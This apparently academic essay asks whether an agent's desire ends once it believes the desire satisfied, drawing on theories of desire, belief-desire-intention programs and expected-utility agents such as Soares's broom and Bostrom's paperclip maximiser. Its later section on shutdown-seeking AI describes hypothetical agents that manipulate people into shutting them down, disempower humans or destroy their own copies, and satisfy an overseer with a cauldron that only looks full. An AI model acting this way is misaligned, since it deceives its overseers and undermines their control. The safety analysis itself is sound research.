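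The other complication is that a disposition can exist while nothing triggers it, which is why, as Pineda-Oliva points out, sleeping people still have desires. He says that the motivational theory predicts the death of desire, because nobody who believes that *X* is the case will be disposed to bring *X* about. But someone with that belief may keep a disposition to bring *X* about that nothing triggers until *X* seems to be missing. The theory is therefore compatible with the desire going dormant as well as with it ending, and can't settle which happens without a rule for telling a lost disposition from an untriggered one.

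Lauria gives two arguments that the motivational theory can't explain the principle at all, and neither is convincing. The first is that acting satisfies a disposition to act, whereas a desire for rain is satisfied if it rains, whatever anyone does. Suppose Romeo could arrange to meet Juliet by writing to her, but runs into her before he has written. According to Lauria, the theory implies that something has gone wrong, because Romeo got what he wanted without acting. But Stalnaker's definition includes both the actions and the outcome they tend towards, so a defender can say that the outcome satisfies the desire and that nothing has gone wrong, just as a heater isn't faulty if it stays off because the sun has warmed the room.

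In the second argument, Othello believes that he has just drunk a gin and tonic and that he can go back in time. Lauria thinks that Othello no longer desires that drink but is still disposed to have it. Lauria's evidence is that Othello would act to get the drink if he went back and wanted it again. But this shows only what Othello would do if he had the desire. Most people would do many things if they came to want to, but that doesn't mean they are disposed to do them now.

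On Lauria's own *deontic* theory, to desire *p* is to represent *p* as what ought to be. He thinks this explains the principle because norms "do not survive their satisfaction". For example, it sounds wrong to say both that Sam ought to answer a question now and that he has answered it. If desires present their objects in the same way norms do, they too should lapse once their owner believes them satisfied.

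The claim about norms is the weak step. Pineda-Oliva replies that a rule against smoking in class still stands while nobody is smoking. Lauria's own distinctions also cause trouble. He separates norms about what someone ought to do from norms about how things ought to be, such as the norm that cancer ought not to exist, and bases his theory entirely on the second kind. Yet Sam's answer is something Sam ought to do, so it falls under the first kind. Lauria says he sees no reason why the two kinds should differ here. But when he introduces the second kind, his examples include Mary's happiness being how things should be, and things having turned out as they should have. In both, the norm is already met. A state that represents the cup's being on the table as how things ought to be could easily coexist with the belief that it is there.

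Pineda-Oliva considers repairing the theory by saying that desire represents *p* as something that ought to be brought about. He grants that this would fit the principle, but objects that it would remove the difference between desire and motivation, whereas Lauria's theory is supposed to place desire between evaluation and motivation. Lauria himself allows exceptions, such as the desire to treat people with respect, which seems compatible with believing that one does. He says his theory requires only that desires behave as the matching norms do. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but it then predicts only that a desire dies when the matching norm would.

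In another of Lauria's examples, depression has removed Romeo's every disposition to act, but he still wants Juliet to fare well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. But if Lauria is right, a desire can exist without any tendency to act on it, so a satisfied person's inactivity is weak evidence that their desire has ended.

Theories that define desire by pleasure or learning fit badly with the idea that a desire ends once its owner believes it satisfied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pleasure theory identifies a desire for *p* with a tendency to be pleased when *p* seems true and displeased when *p* seems false. The pleasure is due when *p* seems true, so the disposition should still exist then. On the learning theory, to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive learning from reward. This learning would strengthen whatever behaviour led to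 *p*, and a desire that ended at the moment of success could hardly contribute to it.

| Theory | What it is to desire *p* | What it predicts once the agent believes *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational | Being disposed to bring *p* about | The disposition ends, or remains with nothing to trigger it |
| Evaluative | *p*'s seeming good | The desire remains, with nothing left to achieve |
| Deontic | Representing *p* as what ought to be | The desire ends only if the matching norm would |
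| Pleasure-based | Being disposed to enjoy its seeming that *p* | The desire remains and gives pleasure |
| Learning-based | Using representations of *p* to drive learning | The desire remains and reinforces what led to *p* |

None of them predicts that the agent will carry on trying to bring about what it believes it already has.

### Desires that seem to outlive success

Aversions are perhaps the clearest counterexamples to extinction. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018 Part 11* (2018) points out that a desire not to be in pain doesn't vanish when one is free of pain. Because the desire persists, people guard against future pain, just as a fear of deep water keeps people on dry land from going in. Other cases involve things people are glad to have. A happily married man may want to be married to his wife, and a runner who won a race last year may still be proud of winning and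 say that she wouldn't have wanted it otherwise.

The usual reply, which comes from Plato, is that a married man who wants to be married really wants to stay married, and a person who is free of pain wants to remain so. These desires are about the future, so the people who have them don't yet believe them satisfied.

This reply is principled in the case of Sam at the Falls. Some tourists want only to have seen the Falls, so they leave after a minute, while others want to stand there all afternoon. The two desires lead to different behaviour, and a person can have either without the other.

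The principle that a desire ends when its owner believes it satisfied is less convincing for pain. Suppose a woman has a headache all morning and takes a tablet that works at noon. She still wants to be free of pain at one o'clock, as she did all morning. A defender of the principle can say that she had a desire about each hour, and that only the one about noon has ended. This keeps the principle true, but nothing in her behaviour suggests that her mind contains a separate state for every hour. A single lasting aversion to pain explains her behaviour just as well. Similarly, a thermostat has one target temperature, and it would be strange to insist that it has a new target each minute just so that each could expire on time.

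Pineda-Oliva offers a better version of the reply for *standing desires*, which last a long time, such as the desire for a long and healthy life. Someone whose life has been healthy so far is still in the process of satisfying this desire, so the principle doesn't yet apply. He treats a lifelong love of chocolate differently. Each desire to eat some chocolate ends when one has eaten it, and what remains is a liking, which he takes to be a disposition to form such desires and not itself a desire. The distinction is reasonable, since someone who has just had enough chocolate isn't moved to eat more. But the reply about long life has an awkward consequence. A person's life is complete only when they are dead and can no longer believe anything, so the principle is true of this desire but never takes effect. A maintenance goal to keep a cup on the table forever raises the same difficulty, because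 the agent never finishes keeping it there.

A defender of the principle can't appeal to the future in the runner's case, because nothing can undo her victory. The defender would have to say that she is glad to have won and no longer wants to win. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker use a similar contrast when they argue that someone can think it good that Obama was elected without desiring it, because that person knows it has already happened. English distinguishes wanting from being glad, but the runner's wanting and her later gladness could be one continuing attitude that we name differently depending on what she believes. If so, the principle correctly describes how we use the word "desire", but the underlying state may persist after she believes she has won.

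*The Logic of the Liver*, Lauria's doctoral thesis, defends the principle that a desire ends when its owner believes it satisfied against apparent counterexamples involving desires about the present, self-reinforcing desires and irrational desires. The irrational desires matter particularly for learned agents. If someone could want what they believed they already had and merely be irrational for it, the principle would be a standard of rationality rather than a fact about all minds, and training might produce an agent that fails to meet it.

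### Satisfying a desire and merely ending it

A desire can end without being satisfied. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell tried to explain what a desire is for by what ends it. On his account, if an animal is restless until something calms it, that is what it wanted. This appeals to people who study creatures that can't report their goals. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2020) quotes Wittgenstein's objection that if I want to eat an apple and someone takes away my appetite by punching me in the stomach, then on Russell's account I wanted the punch. By the same reasoning, a cup robot that works until its battery dies would have had a dead battery as its goal.

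Shaw distinguishes two senses in which a desire can be satisfied. In the first, a desire that *p* is satisfied if *p* is true. In the second, which fits appetites best, a desire is satisfied if it ends in the normal way, where "normal" means how the relevant mechanisms are supposed to work, not what usually happens. Hunger ends normally when someone eats and satiation runs its course, including the feeling of fullness and changes in attention and the senses. A pill that erased the desire to eat would end it without satisfying it.

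An insatiable eater is eating and knows it but still wants to eat, so his desire is satisfied in the first sense but not in the second. This looks like another exception to extinction, though one could say, as with Sam, that he wants to go on eating. The case also suggests that hunger is an imperfect model for cancellation. Food acts on the body as well as on what the eater believes, so convincing a hungry person that they have eaten might not end their hunger.

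Jamie Whyte tried to improve on Russell's account by adding reinforcement. Roughly, a basic desire is for whatever both ends it and makes the agent more likely to repeat the behaviour that led there. This excludes a punch that takes away someone's hunger, since being hit doesn't encourage people to repeat what they were doing. The account handles a pleasant appetite suppressant less well, because the drug ends hunger and people may well take it again, even though it isn't what they wanted when they were hungry.

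Whyte intended the test to apply directly only to basic desires, and to reach the rest in stages. The satisfaction conditions of the basic desires would fix the truth conditions of certain beliefs, since true beliefs are those that lead to successful action. Those truth conditions would then fix what the remaining desires are for. One philosopher has argued in print that this procedure can't deliver the required results. The procedure faces at least one clear difficulty. Any filling food will make a hungry person's trip to the fridge succeed, so hunger alone can't determine whether the belief behind the trip is that there is cheese in the fridge or that there is ham. But a later desire to serve a guest cheese depends on that difference.

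Learned agents give another reason to doubt that we can identify an agent's goal from what reinforced its behaviour. The key-collecting policy was reinforced for opening boxes, but its later behaviour does not suggest that opening boxes was its goal.

### Getting it in the wrong way

An agent can also believe it has what it said it wanted and sensibly keep trying. Suppose Millie is eating a biscuit and says she wants to drink some milk, but she leaves the only milk in the fridge because it has gone off. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) use this case to argue that a desire for *p* can be satisfied by some ways of *p* being true and not by others. They call such satisfaction *ways-specific*.

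Their argument relies on the principle that if a desire is satisfied in exactly those possible situations where *p* is true, its owner is disposed to do whatever they believe will make *p* true. Millie isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes that doing so would make it true that she drinks milk. So drinking just any milk wouldn't satisfy her desire. Yet she does want to drink milk, and if someone pointed out that she really wanted fresh milk, she wouldn't have to take back what she said.

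One could object that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but has a stronger desire not to be sick. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer with the example of Trina, who wants someone to plant a tree in her garden by the end of the day to hide her neighbour's plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees available are bonsais. She has nothing against bonsais, and planting one would have no downside for her, so she has no competing desire. She still makes no effort to have one planted, because a bonsai isn't the sort of tree that would satisfy her desire.

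Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the simpler view that a desire for *p* is satisfied exactly when *p* is true. In one example, Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living room, and his mother gives him a wall hanging. Farokhi Kakesh agrees that the gift doesn't satisfy Jamie's desire, but argues that this is because the report of what he wants is ambiguous and the full content of his desire is narrower than his words suggest.

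The two views have much the same implications for when action stops. Both imply that Jamie may keep looking for a rug after he has one. A robot told to put a cup on the table might believe the cup is there and keep handling it because it is upside down. If training had given the robot the goal of having the cup upright, this would not be a failure of cancellation. Cancellation depends on the agent believing that the outcome obtains in a way that satisfies the goal, and the sentence people use to describe the goal may not specify that way.

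Feeling satisfied isn't a reliable guide to whether a desire is satisfied either. Farokhi Kakesh imagines a blindfolded eater who is told there is chocolate cake on the plate, when it is something else that tastes and smells the same. The eater feels satisfied, but the desire for chocolate cake hasn't been met. Grant and Phillips-Brown describe the opposite case, in which someone works to make their name live on after their death. This person works without expecting to feel satisfied, since they won't feel anything by then. An agent with no feelings could therefore still have goals that it acts on and then drops when it believes they are satisfied.

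### The prediction for learned agents

We can put what the theories agree on in a simple formula. Let *w* be how strongly an agent wants *p*, and let *C* again be its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The push that this goal gives to an action is

*w* × [*C*(*p* if it acts) − *C*(*p* if it does not)].

Suppose the cup is on the floor. The robot is 90% confident that it can get the cup onto the table and certain that the cup won't get there otherwise, so the push is 0.9*w*. Once the robot is certain that the cup is on the table and will stay there, both confidences are 1 and the push is zero, however large *w* is. When the cat appears, the robot might be 95% confident that the cup will stay on the table if it moves the cup back from the edge, and 50% confident if it does nothing. If the goal still exists, the push is then 0.45*w*. If extinction is true, *w* has fallen to zero and the robot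 ignores the cat.

The theories disagree about what happens to *w*, but they agree that the desire stops prompting action once the robot is certain that the cup is there and safe. On the evaluative and deontic theories, the cup's position may still seem good or right, but moving the robot's arm can't improve it. On the motivational theory, the robot has no action left that would bring the outcome about. The pleasure and learning theories don't define desire by action, so they give this result only for an agent that chooses actions by what it expects them to change. The formula assumes that every agent chooses this way, but training may not produce one that does. A policy that reaches for any cup it sees, much as the hen's chicks come to her call, doesn't take into account what would happen if it did nothing.

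If a learned agent chooses its actions by their expected effects, and believes both that its goal is satisfied in the way the goal requires and that the outcome will last without its help, then that goal should not move it to act. The agent can still have the goal, and can start acting on it again when it sees a threat to the outcome or changes its mind. But if the agent meets these conditions and still acts, something other than that goal must be moving it.

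## Formal agents that drop an achieved goal and formal agents that do not

Computer scientists have defined some agents precisely enough that we can work out what they do once they believe they have achieved their goal. This depends mostly on how the design treats belief. If the agent either believes something or does not, the designer can add a rule that it drops a goal once it believes the goal is achieved. If the agent has only degrees of confidence, it never simply believes it has succeeded, so whether it stops depends on what more it could do and what it would lose by doing it.

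### A rule for giving up a goal

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to state exactly when an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, present the definition, an agent *x* has a persistent goal that φ if:

- *x* has chosen that φ come true later, meaning that φ is false now and true at some future time;
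- *x* believes that φ is false;
- before *x* gives up this choice, *x* comes to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

The last condition stops the agent from giving up the goal too early. If the robot drops the cup on its way across the room, it believes neither that the cup is on the table nor that it never will be, so it keeps the goal. The condition doesn't require the robot to give up the goal once it believes the cup is there.

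That follows from another assumption, which Cohen and Levesque call *realism*: an agent can choose only among the possibilities it believes to be open. If the robot believes that the cup is on the table, the cup is on the table in every possibility it can choose. Choosing that φ come true later would require a possibility in which the cup is not there yet, so the robot no longer has the goal. The strictest form of the death of desire principle is therefore a theorem about these agents.

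Munindar Singh noticed that, under this rule, an agent that has just rung an alarm can't intentionally ring it again straight away. The agent believes that it has just rung the alarm, so it can't have the persistent goal of having just rung it. Creel and colleagues reply that an agent intends an action for its outcome, and that repeating the action can have a different outcome. The second ring warns whoever is within earshot by then, and each stroke of a lumberjack's axe makes a deeper cut. This seems right about alarms and axes, but it makes the rule harder to test, because an observer can nearly always describe an agent that keeps going as having moved on to a new goal.

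Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compare three levels of commitment. Agents at all three levels drop an intention once they believe it has succeeded. A *blindly* committed agent drops an intention only then. A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it stops believing that success is possible, and an *open-minded* agent also gives up if it no longer has the goal that the intention served.

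They also prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, provided that it never keeps an intention forever. The agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded, so if it can't keep the intention forever, it must eventually have that belief. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent does, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. It would hold for a robot that misread its camera and left the cup on the floor. To conclude that the agent actually succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, an assumption they admit real agents often can't satisfy.

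### Programs that watch for success

Programmers have built these ideas into *belief-desire-intention* programs, which store beliefs and intentions explicitly. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) describes such a program as having a list of beliefs, a library of plans and a set of plans under way. Each library entry has the form *e* : ψ ← *P*, which means "to deal with event *e*, run plan *P* if you believe ψ". When a request for a cup arrives, the program finds an entry for that event whose condition its beliefs satisfy, and begins that plan. If the plan fails, the program looks for another.

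Many of these languages treat a goal as a task, such as "drink water", rather than an outcome, such as "not being thirsty". A program that stores only the task has no outcome to compare with its beliefs, so it finishes when the plan runs out. Programs in two earlier languages that did store outcomes could still sometimes pursue goals they had already achieved. Sardina and Padgham's language writes a goal as Goal(φₛ, *P*, φ_f), which means "achieve φₛ by running *P*, and fail if φ_f becomes true". If *P* ends while φₛ is still false according to the belief list, the program runs *P* again. If φₛ becomes true while *P* is running, the program abandons the rest of *P*. A robot programmed this way would stop in the middle of the room if it saw a child put the cup on the table. The same rule applies to subgoals. If an agent goes out to buy a can of soda because it is thirsty, and someone gives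 it water on the way, it abandons the shopping trip because it is no longer thirsty.

Programs in the language can also create goals. In one example, a cleaning robot adopts the goal that the room not be dirty when it isn't busy and believes the room is dirty. The goal disappears once the robot believes the room is clean, but the rule that created it stays in the program and produces a new goal the next time the room gets dirty. Once we know that the goal is gone and the rule remains, there seems to be nothing further to find out about whether the robot's desire for a clean room ended or only went dormant.

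Goals and beliefs are clearly separable in these programs, since an engineer could add "the cup is on the table" to the belief list without changing the goal, and the robot would stop. But this works only because belief is all or nothing. In the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, an agent believes φ exactly when φ is true in every world it considers possible. If the robot considers it even slightly possible that its camera is faulty and the cup is on the floor, it doesn't believe that the cup is on the table, and it keeps going. In practice, some routine has to turn an uncertain camera image into a definite entry on the belief list, which discards the remaining doubt.

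### When one more check is worth making

An *expected-utility* agent keeps the doubt. It chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the problem using the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Extra water earns nothing once the cauldron is full, but a broom that is only 99.9% confident it is full, and has buckets to spare, can make success slightly more likely by adding more. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might require water a little above the brim.

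We can work out exactly when the broom does more. Let *w* be the value of a full cauldron, *p* the probability that it is full if the broom does nothing further, *q* the probability if the broom acts, and *c* the cost of acting. Doing nothing has an expected utility of *pw*, and acting has an expected utility of *qw* − *c*. So the broom acts only if

(*q* − *p*)*w* > *c*.

The left-hand side is the push from the previous section, which now has to exceed the cost.

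Suppose the broom is 0.99 confident that the cauldron is full and can go back to check. Looking doesn't add water, and it doesn't raise the broom's confidence on average, because the broom might find that the cauldron is not full. The check is useful only because the broom can then add any missing water. If a check catches nine out of ten shortfalls and the broom corrects them, the probability of a full cauldron rises to 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.999, a gain of 0.009. With *w* = 1, the broom stops if the penalty for checking is 0.01, but checks if the penalty is 0.001.

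A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the probability by only 0.0009, to 0.9999. Even if each check lowered the broom's utility by just 0.001, the broom would stop after one. If a full cauldron were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the broom would make only three more checks, because each check leaves a tenth as much doubt for the next one to remove. If checks didn't lower its utility at all, the broom would always have a reason to make another.

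Nick Bostrom's best-known example works because the agent loses nothing by checking whether it has achieved its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. In a version with a million paperclips, Bostrom adds that the agent may never rule out having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them.

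An agent that wants only paperclips does not value certainty for its own sake, so counting is worthwhile only if a count of nine would lead it to make a tenth. A doubt that no action can reduce also gives the agent no reason to act. If its senses and memory might all be wrong together, counting again with the same senses does not reduce that doubt, so the agent could remain unsure forever and still have no reason to keep counting.

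Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this kind of behaviour *entrenchment*. They derive it by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, never assigns zero probability to anything that could happen, and values only reaching its goal. An agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips might make a million and be 99.999% confident of success, but it would still look for ways to raise that confidence, until it was competing with people for resources. If the goal is exactly a thousand, the agent has no reason to make spares, but it might still keep recounting. A deadline also helps, but the agent may be unsure what time it is. Goldstein and Robinson allow that for some goals the agent may eventually run out of useful actions.

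The most important assumption is that the agent values only its goal, which sets *c* to zero. Most people, by contrast, check a locked front door once and then leave because they have somewhere to be, rather than because they are certain it is locked.

### Why indifference is not stopping

Suppose now that the broom's goal was only to fill the cauldron once, so that nothing later can undo the success, and that the broom could be completely certain it has filled it. Both *p* and *q* are 1, and the push is zero. Standing still, fetching more water and sweeping the floor all have the same expected utility, *w*, so the broom has no more reason to stand still than to do anything else.

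Something else then has to determine what the broom does, such as another goal, however weak. If the broom also values saving effort a millionth as much as a full cauldron, it stands still, whereas if it values carrying water that much, it carries water all day. If it has no other goal, the outcome depends on how its program breaks ties. A common routine for finding the largest number in a list returns the first one when several are equal, so a broom that used it and had "fetch water" at the top of its list of actions would keep fetching water because of the list's order, not in order to fill the cauldron.

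A belief-desire-intention program avoids this problem because it acts only by carrying out a current plan. When it drops the goal, it drops the plan, and if no other plan is under way, it does nothing by default. Many learned policies have no such default because they produce some output at every step. If training did not favour any output over another once a task was over, a network's later behaviour could be little more than habit. The household models that switched on a lamp and then kept issuing navigation commands may have been in this position, though nothing in their behaviour confirms it.

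Complete certainty is also unusual. An agent that always assigns some nonzero probability to failure will rarely be exactly indifferent between its options, and a maximiser chooses the better option however small the difference. If nothing outweighs it, a one-in-a-billion gain in the probability of success determines the choice just as a gain of one half would.

### Outcomes that have to last

Discussions of the cauldron example usually conflate two goals. If the broom only has to fill the cauldron once, its remaining doubt is whether it has already done so. It may have misjudged the water level, but a leak tomorrow doesn't matter. If the cauldron has to stay full, or be full when Mickey comes back, future risks matter too, as they did when the cat approached the cup.

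Suppose the cauldron has a 1% chance of springing a leak each hour, and nobody will refill it. The probability that it is still full after 100 hours is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the broom can seal the cauldron and cut the risk to 0.1% an hour, the probability rises to about 0.90. If the goal is to have a full cauldron 100 hours from now, the push towards sealing it is therefore about 0.54*w*. The broom's certainty that the cauldron is full now does not weaken that push.

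This is what the previous section called guarding, and an expected-utility agent does it without a special rule. The cleaning robot's rule creates a goal only when it believes that the room is already dirty, so it does nothing when someone in muddy boots approaches the door. Both are reasonable versions of "keep it so", but only the expected-utility agent has work to do while everything is in order. That can be a great deal of work, because there is almost always another risk to reduce. A designer who scores the state of the cauldron at the end of the day has given the broom this sort of goal, even if the instruction was only to fill the cauldron.

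### Attempts to make the agent stop

An obvious repair is to restore a yes-or-no belief by setting a threshold, so that the agent counts its goal as achieved once its confidence reaches, say, 0.99. This makes the broom stop in the ordinary case, and it is probably close to what most working robots do. But a sensible threshold depends on what is at stake, and one that suits a cup would be reckless for a valve in a chemical plant. Another problem arises when there are many tasks. If the broom fills 100 cauldrons and is 0.99 confident about each, independently, it counts every one as full, although the probability that all are full is only about 0.37. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent that believes each of a hundred claims also believes them all together, so confidence above a threshold is not the kind of belief their rule was written for. A threshold also doesn't restrain the agent before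 it is reached. An agent that has reached 0.98 by ordinary means, and can reach 0.99 only by extraordinary ones, still has a reason to use them.

Adding a penalty for each action looks more principled, since the condition for further action already has a term for it. With *w* = 1 and a penalty of 0.001 per action, the broom will not act for a gain in probability below 0.001. The difficulty is deciding what to penalize. A fixed penalty per action limits how many actions the agent takes, but not how large their effects are. If the broom could enchant a thousand more brooms with a single command, and so raise the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.9999, the gain of 0.0099 would far exceed the penalty for one command, and the other brooms' actions might not be penalized at all. To avoid this, the designer would have to penalize all the effects that people care about, including effects that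 nobody has thought of. If the penalty is too high, however, the broom never fetches the first bucket.

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing broom might accept any option with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Once it is 0.99 confident that the cauldron is full, doing nothing is good enough, but so is flooding the castle or building a second broom that maximises. Satisficing therefore allows the agent to stop without requiring it to, much as indifference does. The designer could also require the agent to take the acceptable option with the least effect on its surroundings. That would help, but the agent's restraint would then depend on how effect is measured, which raises the same difficulties as a penalty on action.

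Goldstein and Robinson instead propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. The designers put a barrier between the agent and its off switch, and remove the barrier when the agent has done something useful. In one of their examples, the switch is in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and people offer the agent access in return for completed tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off instead of using the skill against anyone.

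An agent whose goal is to make paperclips can keep doubting whether it succeeded, but an agent whose goal is to shut down does nothing once it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent might falsely believe it had made a thousand paperclips, but could hardly believe falsely that it no longer existed, since it would have to exist to believe anything. The proposal therefore gets an agent to stop without cancellation. The agent never believes its goal is satisfied, and it stops because satisfying the goal ends its existence.

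Another doubt is that an agent might try to disempower people before its attempt, for fear that failure would leave it no second chance. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this would be riskier for the agent than making a reasonable attempt, because people might fight back, or might just turn it off. That is plausible as long as people would be glad to turn it off. They concede that an agent that expects to be turned back on, particularly one with a second goal, has a reason to set up defences before a temporary shutdown, and they think permanent shutdown is safer. But people can restart a program from a saved copy, so an agent seeking permanent shutdown would need it to last, and might want to destroy its copies first if it counted them as itself. Goldstein and Robinson mention a drastic version of this worry, in which such an agent tries to destroy the whole world to make sure that no part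 of itself survives.

A 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues raised a further objection: an agent that wants shutdown will try to manipulate people into providing it. Asked for cute images, for example, it might produce disturbing ones so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a fault in how people have set up the agent's surroundings, and one that they can discover safely, because the agent is then off and they can try again. They suggest, for example, responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the agent barely running, so that doing the task gets it shut down sooner. They also accept that the agent may be less useful than its rivals, which gives companies a reason to build something else. The design also seems to leave the agent with no interest in the task itself, only in getting whoever controls the barrier to shutdown to remove it, so the agent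 will settle for a cauldron that merely looks full if that person will accept it.

### How much of the philosophers' prediction survives

The theories of desire agreed that a goal stops prompting action once its owner is certain that the outcome obtains and will last. This is also true of expected-utility agents, but their incentive to act declines gradually as their confidence rises, and no level of confidence short of certainty removes it on its own. A broom that is 99.9% confident the cauldron is full will keep adding water if doing so has no downside, whereas one that is only 60% confident has no reason to act if it can't affect the result. Telling an agent that it can do nothing more should therefore weaken a goal's influence on its actions more reliably than telling it that it has succeeded.

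The broom's desire persists after it is satisfied. However confident the broom is that the cauldron is full, it still prefers a full cauldron to an empty one, which is why it goes back to work when it learns of a leak. Cohen and Levesque's agents do lose their goals, but only because Cohen and Levesque define a goal for φ so that an agent cannot have it while believing φ.

With graded belief, the agent's other goals also matter a good deal. Suppose the broom has a second cauldron to fill, empty and just as valuable, and is 90% confident that it can fill it. The push towards filling the second cauldron is 0.9*w*, against 0.009*w* for going back to check the first. If the broom can do only one of these now, it goes to the empty cauldron and behaves just like an agent with a rule for dropping achieved goals. Their behaviour differs once the broom runs out of empty cauldrons, or when there are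 enough brooms to do everything at once.

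## Whether behaviour shows which part is belief and which part is goal

Suppose a robot can make certain, at a cost *c*, that a cup is on the table. Let *p* be its confidence that the cup is already there, and *u* how much it wants the cup there. The condition for further action that applied to the broom then becomes

(1 − *p*)*u* > *c*.

One such robot, the keen one, might have *u* = 10 and be 90% confident that the cup is there, while another, the lukewarm one, has *u* = 2 and is only 50% confident. The left-hand side is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the keen robot and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the lukewarm one, so both act when the cost is below 1 and stay put when it is above 1. Testing them at every possible cost would reveal no difference, although only the keen robot more or less believes that its goal is satisfied.

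The difference shows once their beliefs change. If both robots become certain that the table is empty, the keen robot will accept a penalty of up to 10 for acting, but the lukewarm robot will accept only up to 2.

An agent at rest is the extreme case, because the left-hand side is zero whenever *p* is 1 or *u* is 0. A robot standing idle beside a table with a cup on it may therefore be satisfied, or may never have had a goal about cups. Moving the cup to the floor only sometimes shows which is true. If the robot puts the cup back, it probably had the goal of keeping it on the table. If it does nothing, it may have had an achievement goal that it has finished with, or no such goal.

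### What a prize is worth, and when

A wider range of choices can distinguish the keen robot from the lukewarm one. Suppose the owner offers to clear the table and then put a cup on it with 95% probability. The keen robot expects to gain (0.95 − 0.9) × 10 = 0.5 by accepting, and the lukewarm robot expects to gain (0.95 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.9. If the owner charges 0.7, only the lukewarm robot accepts.

That inference assumes that a cup on the table is worth the same to a robot whether or not one was there before. Imagine a robot that is 50% confident, like the lukewarm one, but values a cup on the table at 18 if there was one already and at 2 if there wasn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9 to it, making certain of the cup is worth 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 10, and the owner's offer is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The keen robot's figures are also 9, 10 and 9.5, so the two robots make the same choices, even though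 the keen one is 90% confident that its goal is satisfied and the other is only 50% confident.

Economists call this *state-dependent utility*: the value of a prize depends on which state of the world the agent turns out to be in. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general argument. Suppose an agent assigns probability *p*(*s*) to each state *s*, and an option *f* gives it the prize *f*(*s*) in that state, which it values at *u*(*f*(*s*)). Take any other probabilities *q*(*s*), none of them zero. Then

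Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] *u*(*f*(*s*)).

Two agents with different beliefs, *p* and *q*, will make the same choices if the second values prizes *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) times as much as the first in each state *s*, because every option then has the same expected utility for both. This assumes that the agents maximise expected utility, regard every state as possible and can't affect which state is true. Savage's theorem appears to give a single set of probabilities only because of a convention that a prize has the same value in every state, and nothing in an agent's choices supports that convention.

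The robot that values the cup at 18 or 2 is contrived, but the same problem arises with money. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting $100 if an event happens and $100 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they think the event has a probability of one half. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't, and a euro is worth the same to them either way. Then the $100 is worth half as much to them if the event doesn't happen, so their indifference implies that they give the event a probability of one third. Without knowing which currency has a stable value for them, we can't tell which probability they give the event.

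Economists have found that letting the agent influence the states is one way to separate its beliefs from its values. Baccelli proves that if the options lead an agent to shift the probabilities in enough independent ways, only one combination of beliefs and values fits its choices. This assumes that all these ways of using its influence are equally easy for the agent, and that a prize's value in a given state doesn't also depend on the option chosen. Baccelli also shows that some rules of choice other than expected utility can make beliefs identifiable without any influence, but that the choices of an agent that follows expected utility and has no influence never identify its beliefs. Influence is of limited use for identifying whether an agent believes its goal is already satisfied, because the robot can affect where the cup will be in a minute but not whether the cup was already on the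 table when the robot began to choose.

### Trading probability against utility

Savage's theory keeps states of the world separate from the outcomes an agent cares about. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, presents the strong objection that hardly anything is a pure outcome. For example, how much you want a refreshing swim with friends depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how much you mind cramp depends on how likely you think it is to drown you.

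The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, has no such division. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would prefer each to be true, and every proposition gets both a probability and a utility. The utility is the weighted average used in Lewis's argument. The theory assumes that the ranking is complete and continuous, and that every proposition divides into more specific ones without end. It also assumes that "*A* or *B*" ranks between *A* and *B* when the two can't both be true. The last axiom concerns a test for whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. One joins each with "or" to a third proposition that differs from them in desirability, then checks whether the results are still equally desirable. The answer must be the same whichever third proposition one uses.

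Even if an agent meets all these conditions, its ranking leaves some freedom in both numbers. Set the scale so that a proposition that is bound to be true has utility zero, and choose a number *k*. Then replace the probability *P* and utility *V* of every proposition by

*P*′ = *P*(1 + *kV*) and *V*′ = *V* / (1 + *kV*).

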